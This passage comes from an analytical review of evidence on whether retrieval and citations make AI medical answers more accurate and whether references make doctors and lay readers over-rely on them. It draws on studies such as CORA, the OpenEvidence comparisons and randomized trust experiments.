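| List | 30.7 | 41.8 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| Summary | 27.0 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 39.9 |

Every version with citations scored higher than the version without them. However, the scores for facts, lists and summaries measure how closely the wording matches a reference answer, so copying phrases from the source could raise a score without making the answer more accurate.

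The yes-or-no score without citations is also suspiciously low. It averages performance on "yes" and "no", and a program that always answered "yes" would score about the same if 63% of the correct answers were "yes". The difference between the columns may therefore be due to something other than citing. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the models had the same documents when they wrote without citations. If they didn't, the gains include the effect of retrieval.

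Comparing the versions with citations avoids that problem, and on yes-or-no questions the score fell as the citation rules became stricter. Yeginbergen and colleagues note that the models often skipped the citation on these questions when only the prompt asked for it, so the highest score came from the version that cited least. The strict versions also replaced an answer with a refusal when the model repeatedly failed to produce a valid citation, which probably lowered their scores. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from 32 fields including medicine, citations made almost no difference to summaries. The experiment suggests that enforcing citations can sometimes make a model less accurate, and it doesn't establish that citing makes a model more accurate.

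### What retrieval added in CORA

Chanda and colleagues provide better evidence on retrieval. They built CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), which answers questions about skin disease from clinical guidelines, a standard textbook and 7,936 published case reports. For each question, a language model plans the search and fetches the 50 closest documents. If it finds them insufficient to answer the question, it lists what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, up to three rounds in total. A second model then receives the ten best passages and is instructed to answer only from them and list the ones it used.

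Researchers tested CORA with five models writing the answers, and compared each with the same model answering from memory. One test used multiple-choice questions from existing medical question sets. The models may have seen these in training, so the other test used open-ended questions about cases first made public in 2025 or later, after all five models had finished training. For these new cases, CORA searched only older case reports, so it had to reason from similar patients.

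| Model | Gain on existing questions, in points (95% confidence interval) | Gain on new cases, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3 (−0.7 to 1.2) | 3.4 (0.1 to 6.8) |
| Llama 4 | 1.4 (0.2 to 2.7) | 10.9 (6.8 to 15.2) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.8 (0.3 to 3.4) | 9.9 (5.2 to 14.4) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.9 (2.5 to 5.2) | 18.0 (13.1 to 23.0) |
| Gemma 3 | 8.6 (6.9 to 10.2) | 22.7 (17.7 to 27.6) |

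Retrieval helped weaker models most. Without retrieval, GPT-5 already answered 92.7% of the existing questions correctly, which left little room for improvement, while Gemma 3 answered 76.9% correctly.

Retrieval's larger gains on the new cases may be partly because those questions were harder, and not only because the models hadn't seen them. Without retrieval, Gemma 3 got 23.1% of the existing questions and 62.5% of the new cases wrong. CORA reduced those errors by about the same proportion on both, roughly 37% on the existing questions and 36% on the new cases. For GPT-5, the reduction was about 4% on the existing questions and 15% on the new cases, which is consistent with retrieval adding more where training has covered less. That comparison is uncertain because both of GPT-5's gains have wide confidence intervals relative to their size. The tests also differed in format and in what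 CORA searched.

Both columns of the table cover less than half of the questions. CORA's search model judged that it had found enough evidence for 2,207 of the 4,855 existing questions (45.5%) and 437 of the 998 new ones (43.8%). Chanda and colleagues compared only these, so that CORA and the model without retrieval answered an identical set. The results therefore describe how much retrieval helps when a model believes that the search has succeeded. To estimate the gain over all questions, one also needs to know what happens to the rest:

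overall gain = (share with enough evidence × gain on those) + (remaining share × change on those).

If the system answered the remaining questions from memory, its accuracy on them would not change. The overall gains would then be about 0.1 points for GPT-5 and 3.9 for Gemma 3 on the existing questions, and about 1.5 and 9.9 on the new cases. If it answered from inadequate passages, it might do worse than from memory, as the models did in the test by Kim and colleagues when the search missed the evidence. A loss of a quarter of a point on the remaining existing questions would cancel GPT-5's gain.

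These experiments also changed retrieval and citing together. None of them gave models the same passages without asking for a list of them, so how much citing contributed to the gains is unknown. Retrieval is the more likely cause, because the models with the least knowledge gained the most.

### Answers whose citations support them

CORA's answers were right more often when doctors agreed that its sources supported them. In a separate part of the study, doctors read answers that CORA wrote with Llama 4, rated the passages it cited, and could then revise their own answers. Chanda and colleagues told them to rate support regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. Three doctors rated the cited passages for each of 192 questions, and an answer counted as supported if at least two found a citation that supported it.

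CORA was right on 92.9% of questions with a supporting citation and 65.8% of those without one. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supporting citation | 143 | 11 |
| No supporting citation | 25 | 13 |

A hospital could treat a lack of support as a warning sign. Withholding the 38 answers without support would raise the share of correct answers among those shown from 87.5% to 92.9%. This would remove 13 wrong answers, but also 25 correct ones. The hospital would still show the other 11 wrong answers, nearly half of CORA's errors, each with a citation that doctors had accepted.

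The comparison is between answers whose citations doctors accepted and answers whose citations they rejected. CORA cited sources in both groups, so the comparison doesn't show whether citing made its answers more accurate. A common, well-studied disease is easier for a model to recognize and has more textbook passages about it, so answers about it could be both more accurate and better supported. A correct answer also tends to agree with the textbook, which makes its citations more likely to support it. The doctors' own knowledge may also have influenced their ratings, despite the instructions, since a doctor who thinks an answer is wrong will probably read its sources more critically.

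The size of the difference is another reason to doubt that citing caused it. Supported answers were right 27 percentage points more often than unsupported ones, but CORA's retrieval and citing together raised Llama 4's accuracy by only 1.4 points on the much larger set from which these questions came. Citing could explain most of the difference only if it improved some answers and made others much worse.

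In *OpenBioRQ*, the test built from unsolved biomedical questions, answers that cited a wrong paper were about as likely as the others to meet a requirement to ground the answer in evidence. Across 879 answers, the risk ratio was 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31), where 1 means no association. This doesn't contradict CORA's result, partly because it concerns grounding rather than truth. Citing one wrong paper is also a weaker sign of a problem than citing no good one. Every answer cited at least two sources, and 73% of the answers that met the requirement despite citing a wrong paper also cited one that supported them.

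### OpenEvidence compared with general models

Two evaluations gave opposite results when comparing general models with OpenEvidence, which retrieves and cites medical literature. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, found that OpenEvidence did worse, while Feng and colleagues found that it did better. If retrieval and citation reliably made answers more accurate, OpenEvidence might be expected to beat general models.

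| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 in the style of the US medical licensing exam (MedQA) and 500 from HealthBench | 620 that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and 187 from HealthBench |
| General models | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search |
| When they tested OpenEvidence | September 2025 | June 2026 |
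| Judges | GPT-4.1 | 149 doctors, matched to questions by specialty |
| Criteria | Correct exam answers, and points on doctors' rubrics | Which of two answers was better on accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness |
| Result | OpenEvidence scored 89.6% on MedQA (general models 91.4–96.2%) and 74.3% on HealthBench (87.7–97.0%) | OpenEvidence led on all five criteria, with a margin of 24.7 points on accuracy |
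| Funding and interests | US National Cancer Institute, W.M. Keck Foundation and the South Korean government; one author consults for Google | OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors; none of the authors is affiliated with it |

The 24.7-point margin is the share of comparisons OpenEvidence won minus the share it lost, not a difference in how often the answers were right. Doctors judged accuracy without an answer key. They preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two equal in the remaining 40% or so.

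Vishwanath and colleagues found OpenEvidence far behind on HealthBench, while the doctors in Feng and colleagues' evaluation favored its accuracy by 14.1 points. Both evaluations used HealthBench, so the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation. OpenEvidence may have improved in the nine months between the tests, and the choice of judges probably mattered too. When Feng and colleagues had language models repeat the doctors' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. GPT-4.1, which graded the answers for Vishwanath and colleagues, gave its highest score to GPT-5, a model from the same company, but it used a fixed rubric, which leaves less room for favoritism.

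*Nature Medicine* published an expanded version of the study by Vishwanath's team on June 12, 2026. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the new version used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and added 100 questions based on real queries from doctors. Three doctors from a panel of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system had written it. The general models again scored highest, averaging between 3.52 and 3.62 out of 4, according to heise online's *Medicine*.

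The published scores also suggest that the general models had an advantage because they were tested in newer versions. Heise online reports MedQA scores of 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate's AI tool, identical to those in the paper's earlier version, so Vishwanath's team probably reused the clinical tools' answers from autumn 2025.

Feng and colleagues note that the two teams' real queries also came from different tools, the other team's from an institution's ChatGPT service and their own from OpenEvidence. Each kind of tool therefore did better on questions from its own users. Doctors may use OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and ChatGPT to think through a difficult case, so both results could be right for the questions tested.

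Neither group of doctors is a reliable sample of the profession. The 12 came from one institution. OpenEvidence emailed the other survey to 12,000 doctors, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed it, and about half of the 149 already had accounts with the company. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was smaller among doctors without an account (22.6 points) than among those with one (33.8).

Spichak reports that OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the study. The company said the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and it had refused. Eric Oermann, who led the study, said the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. Peer reviewers had separately raised the concern that general models may have learned the answers to public test questions in training. The general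 models still did better on the real queries, which largely avoid that problem.

Neither evaluation isolates the effect of references. OpenEvidence and GPT-5 differ in their underlying models, instructions and answer style. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that poor retrieval may have worsened the clinical tools' answers, or that the general models were stronger. In the other evaluation every system could search, so access to search can't explain OpenEvidence's lead.

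Feng and colleagues varied whether doctors saw the citations. OpenEvidence's margin on accuracy was 24.7 points among doctors who saw only the text and 35.7 among those who also saw the citations. Both groups judged the same answers, so a change in the answers' accuracy can't explain the wider margin. Doctors may have used the citations to judge accuracy better, been impressed by them or recognized which system they came from. The confidence intervals overlap, so some of the difference may also be due to chance.

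The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* found only 11 peer-reviewed evaluations published by January 2026, most of them narrow. OpenEvidence did best on questions that guidelines answer directly, and its accuracy varied in complex cases. The review reports no fabricated citations, but it does report errors of interpretation in answers with accurate citations.

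## Whether references make readers trust answers more than they should

In the survey that OpenEvidence ran, doctors rated its accuracy further above that of the general models when they could see the citations, although the answers were the same. A patient who believes a correct answer because of its references is better off. References do harm when they lead someone to accept a wrong answer that she would otherwise have rejected.

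Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It differs from trust, which researchers usually measure by asking people how they feel about an answer. People can report less trust and still follow the chatbot's advice.

Chanda and colleagues measured reliance among doctors using CORA, their system for questions about skin disease, with two rates:

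adoption of correct advice = wrong answers the reader corrected after seeing the advice ÷ all cases where the reader was wrong and the system was right

resistance to incorrect advice = right answers the reader kept ÷ all cases where the reader was right and the system was wrong.

Suppose a doctor believes that the maximum dose of the invented drug orbelamine is 40 mg, and a chatbot correctly says 20 mg. If she changes her answer, the adoption rate rises. If she correctly believes that the maximum is 20 mg and the chatbot says 40 mg, keeping her answer raises the resistance rate. Ideally, both rates should be 100%. A doctor who copies every chatbot answer scores 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, and one who ignores the chatbot scores the reverse.

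### What doctors did with CORA's answers

Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. The invitation to the study didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

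The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted incorrect advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%).

Both rates depended heavily on whether the doctor thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
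|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Doctors gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, but only two of 25 when none did. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the counts are too small to measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the share of right answers doctors kept runs from 17% to 53% with apparent support and from 79% to 100% without it.

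These cases account for 17 of the 23 right answers that doctors abandoned. In the other six, CORA must have given the same right answer as the doctor, who then changed hers, perhaps by mistake or because the citations made her doubt it.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well the doctors used CORA. Judging from the counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the doctors would have scored higher by copying all its answers. But they would have lost all 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. With perfect reliance, they would have kept those 48 and corrected all 171 errors that CORA could have fixed, for an accuracy of 94%.

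In this study, apparent support accompanied more good changes (93) than bad ones (15), mainly because the doctors had many more chances to be corrected than misled. A better doctor has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. Suppose a specialist is right on 95% of questions and uses a system that is right on 87.5%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 questions, the system could correct her about 44 times and mislead her about 119 times. If she responded to supported advice as the doctors in the study did, she would gain 34 right answers and lose 77. A real specialist would probably defend her answers better than that, but the example shows that a system can improve the average doctor's answers and still make the best doctors' answers worse.

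### Whether the citations caused the difference

The doctors themselves decided which citations were supportive, so apparent support was not randomly assigned. They also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor's opinion of that answer may have shaped both her rating and her decision to switch or not. A doctor who found the answer persuasive may have read the passages generously and then switched, while one who was sure of her own answer may have read them critically and kept it.

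Difficulty could have a similar effect. A doctor who barely understands a question may be more willing both to see support in a passage and to give up her own answer.

Chanda and colleagues took two steps that reduce these problems but can't remove them. They placed a reminder above every rating to judge support separately from correctness, and they hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that a famous source couldn't sway the raters.

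The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how many of the 15 doctors' answers would have been lost anyway, or how much of the overall gain came from the citations, the advice itself or a second look at the question.

Chanda and colleagues say that a proper test would vary the answer and the citations separately. Doctors would see right and wrong answers, each with sources that support it, sources that only match its topic, sources that contradict it, or no sources. If doctors shown a wrong answer with sources on the right topic gave up more of their own right answers than doctors shown it without sources, the citations would be the cause.

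### Experiments that assigned references at random

Most experiments that have assigned references at random used general questions and members of the public. In the largest, Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), 4,927 American adults saw AI-written search answers on nine topics, such as gun control and inflation. Only some participants saw references, and some of those references were invalid or invented. References raised trust on average, and false ones raised it about as much as valid ones.

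Only one of the nine questions, about how often adults need vaccines, asked for medical information. References had no statistically significant effect on trust in that answer, or in an answer about universal healthcare, a policy question. A single topic gives a much less precise result than all nine combined, so references may still increase trust in medical answers, although the experiment doesn't show that they do.

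In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT anything they liked on March 13, 2024. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one or five. For some participants, the citations came from a web search for the answer's text. Others saw random links taken from earlier participants' questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

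The paper's experiment is better evidence that relevant citations increase trust than that random ones do. The abstract states that citations increased trust even when they were random, but the tables support this only weakly. Having citations added 0.39 points to trust, but making them random took away 0.27, so random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with none. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. The analysis also treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about ten, so the results are less certain than they appear.

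Neither experiment measured whether people accepted wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) did, and its results are more favorable to references. The researchers gave 308 American adults hard trivia questions with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Some responses included an explanation, links to sources or both.

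| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources to a bare answer made people agree more when Theta was right and less when it was wrong, as appropriate reliance requires. The explanations made people agree more in both cases.

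References probably helped here because they were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate, so someone who opened one could often see that it contradicted Theta. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when its sources contradicted it. In the CORA study, by contrast, doctors lost most of their right answers when a passage seemed to support the wrong answer.

A system that writes its answer first and then searches for documents that support it may hide disagreement that would have made readers cautious.

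Even with sources, participants agreed with about three-quarters of the wrong answers when Theta also gave an explanation, which is how most chatbots present their answers. Sources also made people more confident. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

There is little evidence from randomized studies in medicine. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (Carl et al., 2026) evaluated UroBot, a urology chatbot that shows references and previews of the source text. A systematic review, *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*, reports that doctors trusted UroBot more than ChatGPT. But UroBot also scored higher on the correctness of its recommendations (73% versus 50%), so doctors had a good reason to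 trust it more, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the references from the effect of better answers. There doesn't seem to be a randomized trial in which patients read the same medical answers with and without references.

### Whether readers can check for themselves

References let readers check an answer only if those readers open the sources, can get access to them, have time to read them and can judge what they say. Developers assume all of this if they argue that readers don't have to take an answer on trust because it has references.

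Many readers don't open the references they are given. In the trivia experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and participants opened at least one source only 26% of the times Theta provided any. Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over it, which revealed the web address but not the page. Even by this generous standard, participants checked citations in only 9.8% of the answers that had them. Of the 101 people shown five citations, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 shown one, so people may check more when given a longer list.

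Being watched also seems to affect how often people click on sources. When Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, the click rate was 64%. None of these figures comes from patients. A patient deciding whether to take a drug has more reason to check sources than someone paid to answer trivia, but may be too ill or frightened to do so.

References encourage some checking. In the experiment by Li and Aral, people who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw the same answers without them. But people who trusted an answer more tended to spend less time on it, so readers who are more likely to believe a mistake may also be less likely to look for it.

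Access is a bigger obstacle when a chatbot cites journal articles than when it cites websites. Few of the websites charge, but readers without a subscription often see only the abstract of an article.

Checking sources takes time, which is a problem even for readers who want to do it. Participants spent about two minutes on a trivia question when they opened a source and about one minute when they didn't. Medical answers can contain far more claims than trivia answers. At three minutes per claim, checking one of GPT-5's long answers in the test by Jin and colleagues would take about one to two hours.

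In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked 26 experienced scientists and engineers at NASA to edit AI-written texts about Mars missions, with a suggested limit of 20 minutes per task. More than half named lack of time as an obstacle to checking. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

The CORA study is the best test of whether readers can judge a source, because it largely removed the other three obstacles. The doctors had the passages in front of them, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and couldn't continue until they had rated each one. They were also working in their own field. Yet in 23 of the 48 cases where CORA contradicted a doctor's right answer, the doctor thought a citation supported the wrong answer.

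A source that is wrong or out of date can support a wrong answer, and a doctor who says it does has read it correctly. Chanda and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. They also suggest that many passages concerned the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence to establish the answer. Doctors who take such a passage as support have misjudged it. We don't know how many of the 23 cases were of each kind, so we can't tell how much it would have helped doctors to read the sources better.

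Checking can fail at any of these points, so it may catch only a small share of errors. In the trivia experiment, participants saw 616 wrong answers with sources. They opened a source for 154 of them and gave the right answer in 37% of those cases, which is about 9% of all 616. The benefit of checking is smaller still, because some of these participants would have been right without opening a source.

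References can still help a careful reader. Among participants who saw a wrong answer with sources, those who opened one were right more often than those who didn't (37.0% compared with 24.2%), although people who click may also be more careful in general. But one reader catching a mistake does little to help others, because a chatbot writes a new answer for each person. The next patient may get the same mistake with a different reference, whereas an editor can fix a mistake in an encyclopedia for every later reader.

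### What US law assumes about checking

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device, so it is exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's device rules. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on those recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients.

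Chatbots are hard to place under the FDA's rules. In February 2024, Stanford HAI described them as falling between websites such as WebMD, which report known medical information without FDA regulation, and devices that interpret a patient's data, which the FDA evaluates carefully. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, had said the agency was struggling to regulate generative AI. Stanford HAI argued that much would depend on whether chatbots could support their claims with accurate references.

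Displaying sources lets clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, but they may not do so, or may miss a mistake if they do. The doctors using CORA had reviewed the cited text before they abandoned their correct answers.

Regulators could also ask developers to test what happens when clinicians review the sources. Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases where the clinician and the system disagree, especially those where the system is wrong. Reporting only that accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% would leave out the 23 right answers that doctors gave up.

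### Designs that might help

The CORA study suggests that showing the cited passage beside the answer isn't enough. *PaperTrail* goes further by splitting an answer into separate claims and matching each with claims in the source papers. It also lists relevant claims that the answer left out and flags evidence that may lack support. Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared it with a simpler display, in which clicking a sentence showed the source text.

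With *PaperTrail*, participants' trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7. But they kept about as much of the AI-written text, averaging 0.75 with *PaperTrail* and 0.73 with the simpler display, where 1 means they changed nothing. They also found *PaperTrail* harder to use. The study is too small to rule out a useful effect, and slow responses left participants even less time to check. Still, making readers trust answers less doesn't necessarily make them correct more mistakes.

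General warnings may have a similar limitation. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested them on people looking for health information. The warnings lowered trust but didn't change participants' confidence in their decisions about whether to rely on the answers.

Color-coding an answer by the model's certainty could in principle direct readers' attention to the weakest claims. Li and Aral marked uncertain text in orange and, for some participants, confident text in green. Both versions lowered trust, though the one with green lowered it less. The colors also lowered trust in the answer about vaccines. If trust in correct and incorrect claims falls by the same amount, readers become more cautious but no better at telling the claims apart.

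Participants in the trivia experiment resisted wrong answers best when Theta gave sources without an explanation. They were right 31.8% of the time when Theta was wrong, compared with 23.1% when it also explained its answer. But when Theta was right, they were right less often with sources alone (73.4% compared with 79.9%). From these figures, sources alone give better results only if the system is right less than about 57% of the time. A good medical system should do much better than that, and a patient usually needs the explanation anyway. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues suggest putting the sources above the explanation, but they didn't test it.

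They also found that participants noticed when an explanation contradicted itself. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers that had an inconsistent explanation, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. A program could look for such contradictions and highlight them. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and spotting a contradiction about drug doses may take more knowledge than spotting one about the population of Brazil.

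Chanda and colleagues propose warning readers when the search found little relevant evidence, and labeling whether each source establishes the answer or only covers the same subject. The label would address the confusion that they believe misled the doctors in their study. However, a judge model would usually have to assign it, and a source wrongly labeled as establishing a claim could be even more persuasive than the citation alone.

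They also suggest requiring a check before a doctor changes her answer. For example, the system could ask her to select the words in the passage that rule out her original choice. If she can't find any, she has a reason to keep her original choice. This would take extra time only when she and the system disagree, which happened in at most 263 of the 736 decisions in the CORA study.
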